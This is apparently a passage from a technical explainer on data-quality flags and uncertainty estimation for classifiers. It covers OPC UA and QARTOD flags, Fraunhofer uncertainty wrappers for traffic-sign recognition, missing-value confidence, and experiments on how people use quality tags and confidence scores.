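Filling a gap creates a value that no sensor measured. The obvious estimate for 06:00 is 14.8 °C, halfway between the readings on either side. If someone reruns the tests on the completed series, the estimate passes them all, because a value halfway between its neighbours is never a spike. OPC UA can mark values as raw, calculated or interpolated, but the mark helps only if it stays with the value.

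Quality flags can also lose detail or disappear when data is stored or exchanged. GE's industrial database converts quality codes from an older version of OPC to its own codes. According to GE's *OPCQOR and OPCQAND Calculation Modes*, functions that combine the full original codes work only if the option to store those codes is turned on. In JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, OPC UA omits the status when it is good, as the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue* specifies. This saves space, but if a program drops the status field by mistake, the next program will treat every bad value as good.

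### Passing flags to the classifier's output

A simple rule can prevent most of these losses. If a classifier uses inputs with flags $q_1, \dots, q_k$ and observation times $t_1, \dots, t_k$, its answer gets the worst flag and the oldest time:

$$q_{\text{answer}} = \max(q_1, \dots, q_k) \qquad t_{\text{answer}} = \min(t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

QARTOD's numbers happen to be in a suitable order for this. The rule needs a few additions:

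- An input without a flag counts as 2, never as 1.
- An average that includes or leaves out flagged readings, or an estimate that fills a gap, gets at least a 3.
- If an input that the classifier needs has a 4 or a 9, the system withholds the answer and names the faulty sensor.
- With a 2 or a 3, the system gives the answer and shows the flag beside the confidence score.

At noon, the buoy's users would then see "no classification: temperature sensor stuck" instead of "normal, 0.97". During a real upwelling, they would see the classifier's answer with a note that the temperature had changed unusually fast.

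The rule becomes too strict for classifiers with many inputs. If each of 100 inputs independently has a 1% chance of a flag of 3, then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of answers will have at least one. Most of those flags may not matter. Engineers can check by running the classifier again with the suspect input set to its lowest and highest plausible values. If the answer stays the same, they can log the flag instead of showing it to users.

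### When a dirty lens looks like a hard case

Some systems use low confidence to decide which inputs need more attention. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates floodwater depth from street cameras. A small roadside computer assigns each picture to one of four levels, from no floodwater to more than 30 cm. It analyses the picture three times and accepts the answer only if all three results agree, the reasoning passes two automatic checks, and the confidence is at least 0.65, or 0.70 for the two deepest levels. Otherwise it sends the picture to a more powerful computer in the cloud for review.

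In a test with 1,000 pictures from street cameras in Tianjin, the roadside model was right 87.6% of the time. The system sent 25.3% of the pictures to the cloud, and the model was right on 96.9% of the rest. The pictures sent to the cloud included all five in which the model had mistaken dangerous flooding for a low-risk level. This is a good result for a method that needs no correct labels once it is running, though the test did not include the review in the cloud.

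The method assumes that every picture is usable. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dirty lens or a frame damaged in transmission also lowers confidence. The system then treats the picture as difficult and sends it to the cloud, which uses computing power without producing a meaningful result. They suggest measuring sharpness, brightness and obstruction first and reporting bad pictures as a camera fault, but they have not built or tested this check.

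The stuck thermometer has the opposite effect, since its bad data produce high confidence. Low confidence therefore does not identify bad data, and high confidence does not rule it out. The right response depends on both the confidence and the condition of the input:

| Input | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes its checks | use the answer | ask a larger model or an expert |
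| Fails its checks | withhold the answer and repair the sensor (stuck thermometer) | withhold the answer and repair the sensor (dirty lens) |

If the input fails its checks, the response is the same in both columns, so the system can check the input first and run the classifier only if the input passes.

### One record for confidence, noise and time

*Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (Hariri and Fischer, September 2026) proposes keeping all this information together in an "evidence record" for each output. The paper covers computers that calculate with physical materials such as light, chemicals or living cells, whose output can drift or become noisy even when they seem to be working normally. Each record would contain the output's value, confidence, noise, drift from calibrated behaviour, time, type and origin.

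A nearby computer combines four of these into a trust score. If $c$ is the confidence, $\sigma$ the noise and $d$ the drift, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the score with equal weights is

$$T = \frac{c + (1 - \sigma) + (1 - d) + f}{4}, \qquad f = e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$$

The freshness $f$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the output ages, at a rate set by $\tau$. The computer accepts outputs with a score of at least 0.75, rejects those below 0.35 and forwards the rest for comparison with other sources.

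In simulations, about 61.5% of all outputs were unreliable, and a system without checks accepted them all. With the trust score, the system accepted unreliable outputs amounting to about 5.0% of all outputs. Part of this improvement came from accepting fewer outputs, but the score also led to smaller errors than confidence alone when both accepted a similar share. Hariri and Fischer have not yet tested the method on real physical computers.

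The record is probably more useful than the score, because the score is an average and three good numbers can make up for a very bad one. An output with perfect confidence, no noise and no drift scores $0.75 + f/4$, so the system would accept it no matter how old it was. A separate limit for each number, like QARTOD's worst-flag rule, would prevent this.

Hariri and Fischer use a strict rule for missing information. If the noise, drift or age is unknown, the nearby computer must forward the output for further checks instead of accepting it, however high its score. An OPC UA server without status codes would label the same output "good".

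## A traffic-sign reader with a separate estimate for image quality

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper, a program that runs alongside an existing classifier and estimates how often its answers are wrong in the current conditions. They wanted a number that can be read as a frequency, unlike Hariri and Fischer's trust score, where 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of such outputs are right. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper with the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car's neural network outputs "speed limit 50", the wrapper might estimate the probability of an error at below 0.2%.

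### Three sources of uncertainty

The wrapper uses a division that Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes its three parts:

- model fit: errors that the network makes even with good pictures, because no model is perfect
- data quality: additional errors because the picture is poor, for example dark or out of focus
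- scope compliance: additional errors because the network is working outside its intended conditions, such as a reader of German signs on an American road

An ordinary test on good pictures measures model fit and gives one average error rate. To estimate the other two, the system needs information about the current picture and location.

Like Becker and colleagues, Kläs sees reason to judge the picture outside the network, because training tends to discard information that doesn't help the network recognise the sign, such as low resolution. A separate program can keep that information and also use instruments the network can't access, such as a rain sensor or a GPS receiver.

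### Grouping pictures by conditions

Engineers build the part of the wrapper that deals with image quality in four steps:

1. They list quality factors that might cause errors, such as rain, darkness, blur and dirt on the lens, and choose a way to measure each. For rain, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, suggest a rain sensor or a second network trained to detect rain.
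2. They run the sign reader on labelled pictures from many conditions. For each picture they record the quality factors and whether the answer was right.
3. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. The tree divides the pictures by their quality factors into groups with different error rates.
4. With new labelled pictures, the engineers count the errors in each group again and calculate an upper bound on its error rate. The new pictures matter because the algorithm chose the groups to fit the old ones, so the old error rates may be too optimistic.

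On the road, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching group and outputs its bound. The tree never examines the sign itself.

Suppose a decision tree first tests whether it is raining at more than 4 mm an hour. If it is, the tree next tests for dirt on the lens; otherwise, it tests for darkness. The table gives invented results for the new pictures.

| Group | Pictures | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
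|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no rain, daylight | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Little or no rain, dark | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Heavy rain, clean lens | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5.8% |
| Heavy rain, dirty lens | 200 | 30 | 15% | 20% |

The network got 60 of the 2,700 pictures wrong, or 2.2%. An engineer who knew only this average would overestimate the error rate on a dry day and greatly underestimate it in heavy rain with a dirty lens.

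The groups also help when the weather changes, because their bounds, unlike a calibrated confidence score, don't depend on how common each condition is. In a rainy month, more pictures fall into the two wet groups, but each group's bound still holds if its new pictures resemble that group's test pictures.

### From zero errors to an upper bound

A test with no errors in 1,000 pictures does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $u$ and the pictures are independent, the probability of getting all 1,000 right is $(1-u)^{1000}$. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

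$$(1-u)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no errors. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%. This 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the network's confidence score.

For a group with $k$ errors in $n$ pictures, a standard method is to find the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

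$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The bound depends on the number of pictures and the level of confidence. These are the bounds for groups without any errors:

| Pictures in the group | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% | 0.92% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.09% |

Engineers usually choose a confidence level well above 95% because a tree has many groups. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance that its bound is too low, the chance that at least one bound is too low is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. At 99.9% confidence, that chance is 2%.

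The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent. A camera takes many pictures of the same sign as the car approaches, and if mud covers the sign, the network may misread all of them. Suppose the 1,000 pictures show 100 signs, ten pictures each, and the network always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound at 95% confidence is 3%, ten times as high.

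### Adding the scope check

The wrapper also estimates the probability $s$ that the car is outside the intended scope. In the simplest version, it compares the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany, and $s$ is either 0 or 1.

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach make the most pessimistic assumption, that the network is always wrong there. If $q$ is the bound from the decision tree, the combined estimate is then

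$$u = s + (1-s)\,q = 1 - (1-s)(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.3\%$ and a 1% chance of being out of scope, the result is 1.3%, most of it from the scope check.

*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, compares three cases in which the network gives the same answer, a speed limit of 50. The coordinates on the poster are for New York and Mannheim.

| Case | Place | Rain | Upper bound on the error probability |
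|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | none | 100% |
| B | Mannheim | none | 0.2% |
| C | Mannheim | 7 mm an hour | 1.7% |

A and B differ only in location. The bound of 100% in New York means that the German tests provide no evidence that the answer is right, not that it is certainly wrong. B and C differ only in the rain, which raises the bound by a factor of 8.5.

The poster also gives a confidence of 99.99% for all three cases, which is the statistical confidence the user requests for the bounds, not the network's confidence in its answer. At that level, a bound of 0.2% requires at least 4,600 test pictures in the group, even if the network makes no errors. The network's own score could also be 0.9999 in all three cases, and a driver who saw only that score could not tell them apart.

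*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) concludes that vehicles perform better if they accept more uncertainty when the risk is low. For example, a car might display a speed limit when the uncertainty bound is 1.7%, but require a lower bound before it accelerates on its own.

### A scope check without a map

GPS can't detect every departure from the intended conditions. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) instead measure how far a batch of recent pictures differs statistically from the training pictures. They mix normal and corrupted pictures in different proportions, record the error rate for each batch, and fit a curve that converts the statistical distance into a score from 0 to 1. The wrapper could use this score as $s$.

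Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) reports a small demonstration in which ten batches of German traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. The two groups are clearly separated, but house numbers look very different from traffic signs, so foreign signs would be a harder and more relevant test. In a second demonstration, with a program that detects people, street scenes that the institute treated as out of scope scored only 0.43 to 0.47.

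The method also needs enough varied pictures. The institute used batches of 50 to fit the curve. If a camera takes 30 pictures of each sign, a batch of 50 would cover about two signs, and it might differ from the training set only because it contained so few kinds of sign.

The combined formula also counts some effects twice. Farhad and colleagues fit their curve with artificially corrupted pictures, so fog would raise $s$ even on a German road. If the decision tree also tests for fog, the formula adds the effect of the fog twice. This makes the estimate too cautious, which is safer than the opposite error but could lead the car to reject usable answers.

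### Using several pictures of the same sign

A sign usually appears in many pictures before the car passes it. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to use these pictures together. After each picture, the system takes the most common answer so far, and in a tie it takes the most recent of the tied answers.

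The harder part is to estimate how likely this combined answer is to be wrong. Groß and colleagues tested three simple rules, each of which starts from the bounds $u_0, \dots, u_i$ for the single pictures:

- multiply them
- take the lowest
- take the highest

Multiplying the error bounds is correct only if the errors are independent. Two pictures with a bound of 5% each would give a combined bound of 0.25%, and ten would give about one in ten trillion, which is far too low if the same dirt covers the sign in all ten.

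The extended wrapper adds four features to the quality factors in the decision tree:

- the share of answers so far that agree with the combined answer
- the number of pictures
- the number of different answers
- the sum of $1-u$ over the pictures whose answer agrees

For example, suppose eight of ten pictures produce "50" and two produce "80", each with a bound of 5%. The four features are 0.8, 10, 2 and $8 \times 0.95 = 7.6$. The tree learns from labelled examples how often the combined answer is wrong for such values, so the wrapper does not have to assume independence.

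For the evaluation, Groß and colleagues used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains 1,307 series of 29 or 30 pictures taken as a car approaches a sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calculating the bounds and 392 for the final test. Software added nine kinds of damage: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. To combine these realistically, they drew on 2.7 million situations simulated from historical German weather data and street locations. They tested each series in the final set under 28 of these situations, using ten consecutive pictures.

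Voting alone reduced the network's error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The error rate after the tenth picture was 3.69%. Voting made no difference for the first two pictures, because when two answers have one vote each, the system keeps the newer one.

Groß and colleagues evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lower scores are better. Giving every picture the average error rate $e$ results in a score of $e(1-e)$, here $0.0557 \times 0.9443 = 0.0526$. A good estimate improves on this by separating right answers from wrong ones. In the table, "separation" is the share of $e(1-e)$ that the estimate explains, calculated from the published scores. Perfect separation would be 100%. The calibration error here is squared, so it can't be compared with the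 expected calibration error. Overconfidence is the part of the calibration error caused by error estimates that are too low.

| Method | Brier score | Separation | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrapper, single pictures | 0.0661 | 10% | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Original wrapper, voting | 0.0498 | 7% | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Multiply the bounds | 0.0490 | 17% | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
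| Take the highest bound | 0.0588 | 7% | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Take the lowest bound | 0.0481 | 11% | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 34% | 0.0010 | 0 |

The extended wrapper had the best Brier score and separation, and no measurable overconfidence. Multiplication separated answers fairly well, but nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Taking the highest bound was safe but much too pessimistic.

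The extended wrapper gave its lowest bound on the error rate, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of the cases. If that bound holds, the average error rate in the remaining third was about 15%. A car could accept the answers in the larger group and wait for more pictures in the smaller one.

The original wrapper was well calibrated but explained only 10% of the variation between right and wrong answers. Any estimate that uses only the conditions has this limit. In a group with a 4% error rate, the wrapper gives the same bound to the 4 wrong answers in every 100 as to the 96 right ones.

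Adding only the first of the four features, which measures agreement between answers, lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, about 90% of the total improvement. The extended wrapper is therefore more useful for catching wrong answers, but it no longer measures image quality alone. A low bound can result from clear pictures, consistent answers, or both.

This comparison did not include the network's own confidence score. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the original wrapper with an uncertainty estimate built into the model and with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a blurry sign, the set might be "50 or 80". The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, but conformal prediction was not designed for that task.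 Combining the wrapper with conformal prediction produced the best sets.

In newer research on the same traffic signs, *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) describes a network that calculates a confidence for each pixel and gives uncertain pixels less weight. This can make the answer more robust, but it does not by itself provide a tested error rate for rain or darkness. Fraunhofer IESE is also working on common definitions. Its *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project to help develop ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification on measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

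### Model uncertainty and reconstruction uncertainty

The wrapper combines everything in one estimate, whereas Joppich, Dorn and colleagues (2021) keep two numbers separate in *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data Using Supervised Autoencoders*. They trained a network on clean pictures to reduce each picture to ten numbers, one per class, and then reconstruct the picture from those numbers.

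To classify a damaged picture $d$, their method searches for the ten numbers $h$ that best explain it:

$$d = m\,C\,g(h) + n$$

Here $g(h)$ is the clean picture that the network reconstructs from $h$, $C$ blurs it, $m$ covers part of it and $n$ adds noise. The method draws many plausible values of $h$, and their spread is the reconstruction uncertainty. For example, if half a digit is missing, many different values of $h$ fit what remains.

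The model uncertainty is the distance from these values to the nearest class, based on where clean pictures of each class usually lie. A large distance means the reconstructed picture is not a typical example of any class.

In tests with handwritten digits, both uncertainties rose as the images became more damaged. At a given level of damage, the reconstruction uncertainty was about the same for right and wrong answers, while the model uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong ones. The reconstruction uncertainty is therefore useful for monitoring image quality, and the model uncertainty is the better guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

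Joppich and colleagues compared the model uncertainty with two established methods. They used dropout to measure how much the network's answers vary, and evidential learning to train a network to estimate how much evidence it has for each class. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Noise level | Two-number method | Dropout | Evidential learning |
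|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.2%, 0.90 | 91.5%, 0.75 | 66.6%, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 75.3%, 0.88 | 75.5%, 0.56 | 12.5%, 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 58.0%, 0.83 | 57.0%, 0.47 | 8.9%, 0.89 |

Dropout was more accurate at the lowest noise level but much worse at detecting its own errors. Evidential learning had the highest AUROC at the highest noise level, but more than 90% of its predictions at that level were wrong.

The results are good for a method that needs no damaged pictures for training. But it needs a mathematical description of the damage, including which part of the picture is hidden and how strong the noise is. It also requires more computation than the other two methods. The study's two datasets, small pictures of digits and of clothing, are much simpler than a wet street at night.

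Neither number is an error probability, so a driver can't directly interpret a reconstruction uncertainty of 0.4 the way they can a bound of 1.7%. Engineers could combine the approaches by adding both numbers to the wrapper's quality factors and counting errors at different values.

### Limits of the bounds

The wrapper needs labelled pictures for every poor condition it is supposed to recognise. Kläs points out that such pictures are rare in representative data and difficult to collect. According to *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), the German benchmark and four other traffic-sign datasets contain only pictures taken in sunny weather. Groß and colleagues had to simulate the rain, so their bounds apply to real rain only if it affects the network in the same way as the simulated rain.

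Combinations of faults make this harder. With nine faults at four levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are $4^9$ = 262,144 combinations. The tree doesn't need a group for each one, because it splits a group only where the training data show a difference. But a rare combination ends up in a broader group, where its errors hardly affect the bound. If 1% of the pictures in a group have both backlight and a steamed-up lens, and the network misreads 60% of those, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the group's error rate.

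The sensors can fail too. If the rain sensor in the poster's case C is stuck at zero, the wrapper outputs 0.2% instead of 1.7%. A network that detects rain from the camera's pictures has a similar weakness, because it depends on the same lens as the sign reader. Quality flags like those on ocean sensors would help. If the rain reading is flagged as suspect, the wrapper could use the highest bound among the groups the picture might belong to. In the invented example, that would be 5.8% in daylight with a clean lens.

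The tree can't account for a factor that nobody listed. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 has a sticker that makes the network misread it. An error rate of 0.1% is well within a bound of 0.3%, so the bound is still correct on average. But if someone puts these stickers on every sign in one street, the network misreads all of them and the wrapper still outputs 0.3%.

Choosing the quality factors takes knowledge of the task. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for networks that identify types of blood cell. They had to design new factors, such as how similar a cell is to its neighbours in the same sample. The new factors improved the estimates for natural killer cells but not for B cells and T cells, which the networks already identified with few errors.

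Groups with sharp borders also cause sudden jumps in the estimate. In the invented example, when rain increases from 3.9 to 4.1 mm an hour in daylight with a clean lens, the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. Gerber and colleagues tested five alternatives with softer borders, using simulated street scenes and a program that detects pedestrians. All five gave smoother estimates but were overconfident. A random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122), but its overconfidence was 0.059, compared with less than 0.000001 for the tree. For a safety system, sudden jumps are probably a smaller problem than overconfidence.

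Finally, a confidence level of 99.9% covers only bad luck in the choice of test pictures, not changes after the test. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A network tested on pictures from 2016 might misread a new sign in perfect weather, and a GPS check would still place the car within the intended scope. Engineers could add the date to the scope check, so that $s$ rises as the test data age. The bounds also apply to only one version of the network. After a software update, engineers have to count the errors in every group again, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

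## Experiments in which people were shown the quality of the data

An uncertainty wrapper can estimate how often a classifier is wrong in heavy rain, but the estimate is useful only if it changes what people do. Researchers began testing this with ordinary tables, long before most people used classifiers. They added data-quality tags, which rate how reliable each column is, and checked whether people made different choices.

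### Quality tags on tables

In *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999) asked people to choose among a handful of options described on paper. Some participants saw no tags rating the quality of the data, some saw tags with two levels, and some saw tags with a numerical score. When the options were clearly different, the tags changed which one most people preferred, but participants agreed with each other about as much as they did without tags. Price and Shanks (2011), who later ran a similar experiment, wrote in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* that it remained unclear which format worked better.

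In *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003) studied how experience and time pressure affect the use of data quality tags. Professionals used the tags more than novices did. The paper recommends tags for managers who don't know the field the data come from, since they can't judge the data from memory. Tags may therefore work best for experienced decision-makers with an unfamiliar database, and less well for beginners.

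Both experiments used the label "reliability" without explaining it, and people may have understood it differently. Price and Shanks first interviewed nine people who made decisions with data at work. They preferred the word "accuracy" and a traffic light, with an explanation of what the rating meant and how it was calculated. One said she would not trust a quality rating without that explanation.

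Price and Shanks then asked 62 postgraduate students to choose a rented flat from a database of 100. About half saw a traffic light on every column, with a red light for commuting time. One flat was clearly the best if the commuting times were right, but less attractive if they were wrong. Some students used software that ranked flats by adding up their scores on the chosen criteria. The rest used software that sorted flats by the most important criterion and used the next one only to break ties.

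| Ranking method | Chose the favourite flat, no tags | Chose the favourite flat, tags | Extra time with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up scores | 12 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 54% |
| Most important criterion first | 7 of 14 | 6 of 17 | 22% |

The group's favourite flat stayed the same under both methods. Only the 54% increase in time was statistically significant. The fall from 12 of 15 to 8 of 16 is 30 percentage points, but with groups this small, a significance test reliably detects only differences of around 50 points or more, so the table alone can't show that the tags had no effect on choices.

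The students' explanations are better evidence. Of the 33 who saw the tags, only two left out commuting time because of its poor quality. All but one of those who used it understood the red light, but they considered commuting time too important to ignore. Some assumed the error was small or planned to check the time when they visited the flat. One said she had to use it because "it was all that was available".

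This was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that real commuting times vary between flats with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and that the errors in the database have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the best estimate gives a listed difference the weight

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 10^2} = 0.5$$

A flat listed as 20 minutes closer than average is then probably about 10 minutes closer, which is still worth knowing. But the red light did not show how large the error was, and students could only include a criterion or leave it out, because the software had no option to give it half weight.

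To find out where the extra time went, Price and Shanks asked 13 more people to think aloud while using the software that added up scores. The seven with tags spent 29% of their time working out the task and choosing criteria, compared with 16% for the six without. Two of the people with tags said repeatedly that they shouldn't use commuting time, and then used it.

An earlier computer experiment by Shanks and Tansley (2002) had found that tags changed the preferred choice in only one of four comparisons, which was a very simple task with four criteria. Price and Shanks advise against general use of tags on this evidence. Participants in these experiments did not have to live in the flat they chose. Price and Shanks add that people might pay more attention in an emergency room, where using bad data has serious and quickly visible results.

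### Confidence scores and joint accuracy

Confidence scores have a clearer effect on whether people follow a model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict, with a model's help, whether a person's income was above a certain level. Some participants saw the model's confidence as "correct N times out of 10". They followed the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who did not see the model's confidence.

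The paper concludes that joint accuracy may also depend on whether people know enough that the model doesn't. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 60% on the other half, and its confidence scores correctly show which half is which. Someone who always follows it is right 75% of the time. If they follow it only on the easier half and decide the rest themselves, their accuracy is

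$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times h$$

where $h$ is their own accuracy on the harder half. At 60%, the result is still 75%. At 80%, it rises to 85%. Someone who looks at the same bad sensor reading as the model will probably make the same mistake, whereas a mechanic who can walk over and listen to the machine has a better chance of correcting it.

In some later experiments, AI help improved people's results. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that people classified 78.0% of cases correctly when working alone, 82.5% with an AI helper that gave its confidence, and 81.5% with one that described its own strengths and weaknesses. That is about two more right answers out of 40, but the AI's answers alone might have produced the same gain. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared interfaces and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was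 wrong.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin-cancer screening experiment in which stating the model's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10", helped people rely on the model more appropriately. The effect depended on their age and familiarity with statistics.

A displayed score can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), another experiment on income prediction, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence. If a classifier gives a score of 0.97 on data from a stuck sensor, displaying that score could make the operator more confident too.

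### What recent experiments leave out

None of these confidence experiments varied the quality of the input separately from the model's confidence. Doing so requires at least four kinds of case, with high and low confidence each paired with good and bad data. Published experiments that do this with people are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026.

A few experiments come close to showing people the quality of the data. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested messages about information that people had and the model lacked. The messages changed how participants combined the information but did not make them more accurate overall. A general message at the start seemed to make people avoid the model's advice, but this effect was weaker when they also saw repeated reminders of which facts the model lacked. A warning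 that names the missing sensor may therefore work better than one that only says the data are incomplete.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that varied whether the AI was right and how certain it was. Participants could use its answer or do more research. Those who chose more research said whether they thought the AI was wrong or they needed more information. This question would also be useful in testing data-quality displays, because it separates distrust of the model from a wish for better data.

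Researchers have tested displays of sensor status much less. *Sensorium* (2026), which presents a system for recording surgical data, reports a survey of seven users from one laboratory. All seven gave the top score of 5 to the statement that they could clearly see whether the sensors were ready. The six who answered about understanding and responding to warnings or sensor failures gave an average score of 4.33. This suggests that a status display can be easy to read, but the users were not judging an AI's answer.

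*NANO* (2026) presents a model that receives estimates for some of its inputs, along with a stated confidence in each estimate. The tests varied the stated confidence and the real quality of the estimates separately. In a related test, the model improved the numerical estimates on average in all 30 comparisons at low and medium confidence, but in only 11 of 30 at high confidence. It still improved most individual values at high confidence, so a minority of larger errors must have outweighed the gains.

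### Would the missing reading change the answer?

Users can't tell from a sensor-failure warning alone whether the sensor is worth repairing before they act. *Missing Value Uncertainty* (Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues) proposes a way to estimate how likely the classifier's answer is to stay the same once someone supplies the missing values.

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a pump has a worn bearing or a clogged filter, and the pressure sensor is blocked. From the other readings, there is a 60% chance that the pressure is normal, in which case the classifier would give "worn bearing" a probability of 0.95. If the pressure is low, it would give it only 0.30 and answer "clogged filter". The average probability of a worn bearing is

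$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.69$$

Burnett and colleagues call this "soft confidence", which is confidence in the usual sense, the probability that the answer is right. Their "hard confidence" is the probability that the answer will stay the same, which is 0.60 here.

A second pump might also have a soft confidence of 0.69, but with the same probability of 0.69 whatever the pressure. Its hard confidence is 1, so cleaning the sensor would not help, and an engineer should look for other evidence. In symbols, if $\Phi_j$ is the probability that the classifier would give class $j$ with complete data, then

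$$c_{\text{soft}} = \max_j \, E[\Phi_j] \qquad c_{\text{hard}} = \max_j \, P(\text{class } j \text{ has the highest } \Phi)$$

where both are calculated over the possible missing values.

One way to estimate hard confidence is to fill in the missing values many times with plausible ones and classify each version. This can be very slow for pictures, so Burnett and colleagues developed a direct method:

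1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete data.
2. Hide parts of the data and mark which parts are hidden.
3. Train a second network to predict, from what is left, the range of probabilities the first classifier would give with complete data.

In use, the program draws 1,000 sets of probabilities from the predicted range and counts how often the same class comes first.

To check the result, they hide part of a complete input, record the answer, and then reveal the rest. Among 100 answers with a hard confidence of 0.80, 80 should stay the same. Their Missing Value Calibration Error averages the gaps in the same way as the expected calibration error:

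$$\text{MVCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{cons}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar hard confidence, $\mathrm{conf}$ is its average hard confidence, and $\mathrm{cons}$ is the share of answers that stayed the same. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a classifier that always outputs "worn bearing" would have an error of zero. Engineers therefore have to measure accuracy and ordinary calibration as well.

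In one test, the researchers hid the top or bottom half of photographs of faces, and the classifiers had to recognise blond hair, eyeglasses or a smile. Filling in the missing half 30 times took about 91 minutes for one picture, while the direct method took 0.9 seconds. After adjustment on separate examples, both methods had an error of 0.6% for hair. For smiles, the direct method had an error of 7.0%, compared with 1.4% for filling in the missing half, and its accuracy with half the face missing was 77%, compared with 86%.

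In the next test, they divided pictures into 16 squares, treated each square as a sensor, and dropped squares at random. The StarCraft pictures show positions in a computer game. They compared the direct method with a classifier that was trained to handle missing squares and estimated its uncertainty with a simple rule.

| Pictures | Direct method: accuracy | Direct method: MVCE | Simple rule: accuracy | Simple rule: MVCE |
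|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.7% | 3.5% | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 4.6% | 74.7% | 7.4% |
| StarCraft | 78.5% | 1.1% | 71.2% | 5.8% |

The simple rule was better for digits, which usually remain readable with some squares missing. The direct method is more useful when the answer often depends on the missing parts.

Real sensors rarely fail at random. Dirty water might block the pump's pressure sensor and clog its filter at the same time, so a blocked sensor would be evidence of a clogged filter. On the StarCraft pictures, a network trained with random gaps had an error of 2.0% before any adjustment when the test gaps were also random. The error rose to 8.6% when squares containing game units were more likely to disappear.

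The method also needs complete training data, and it handles only values that the system has identified as missing. A stuck or stale reading has to fail a quality check before the method can handle it. Burnett and colleagues have not tested how people respond to hard confidence.

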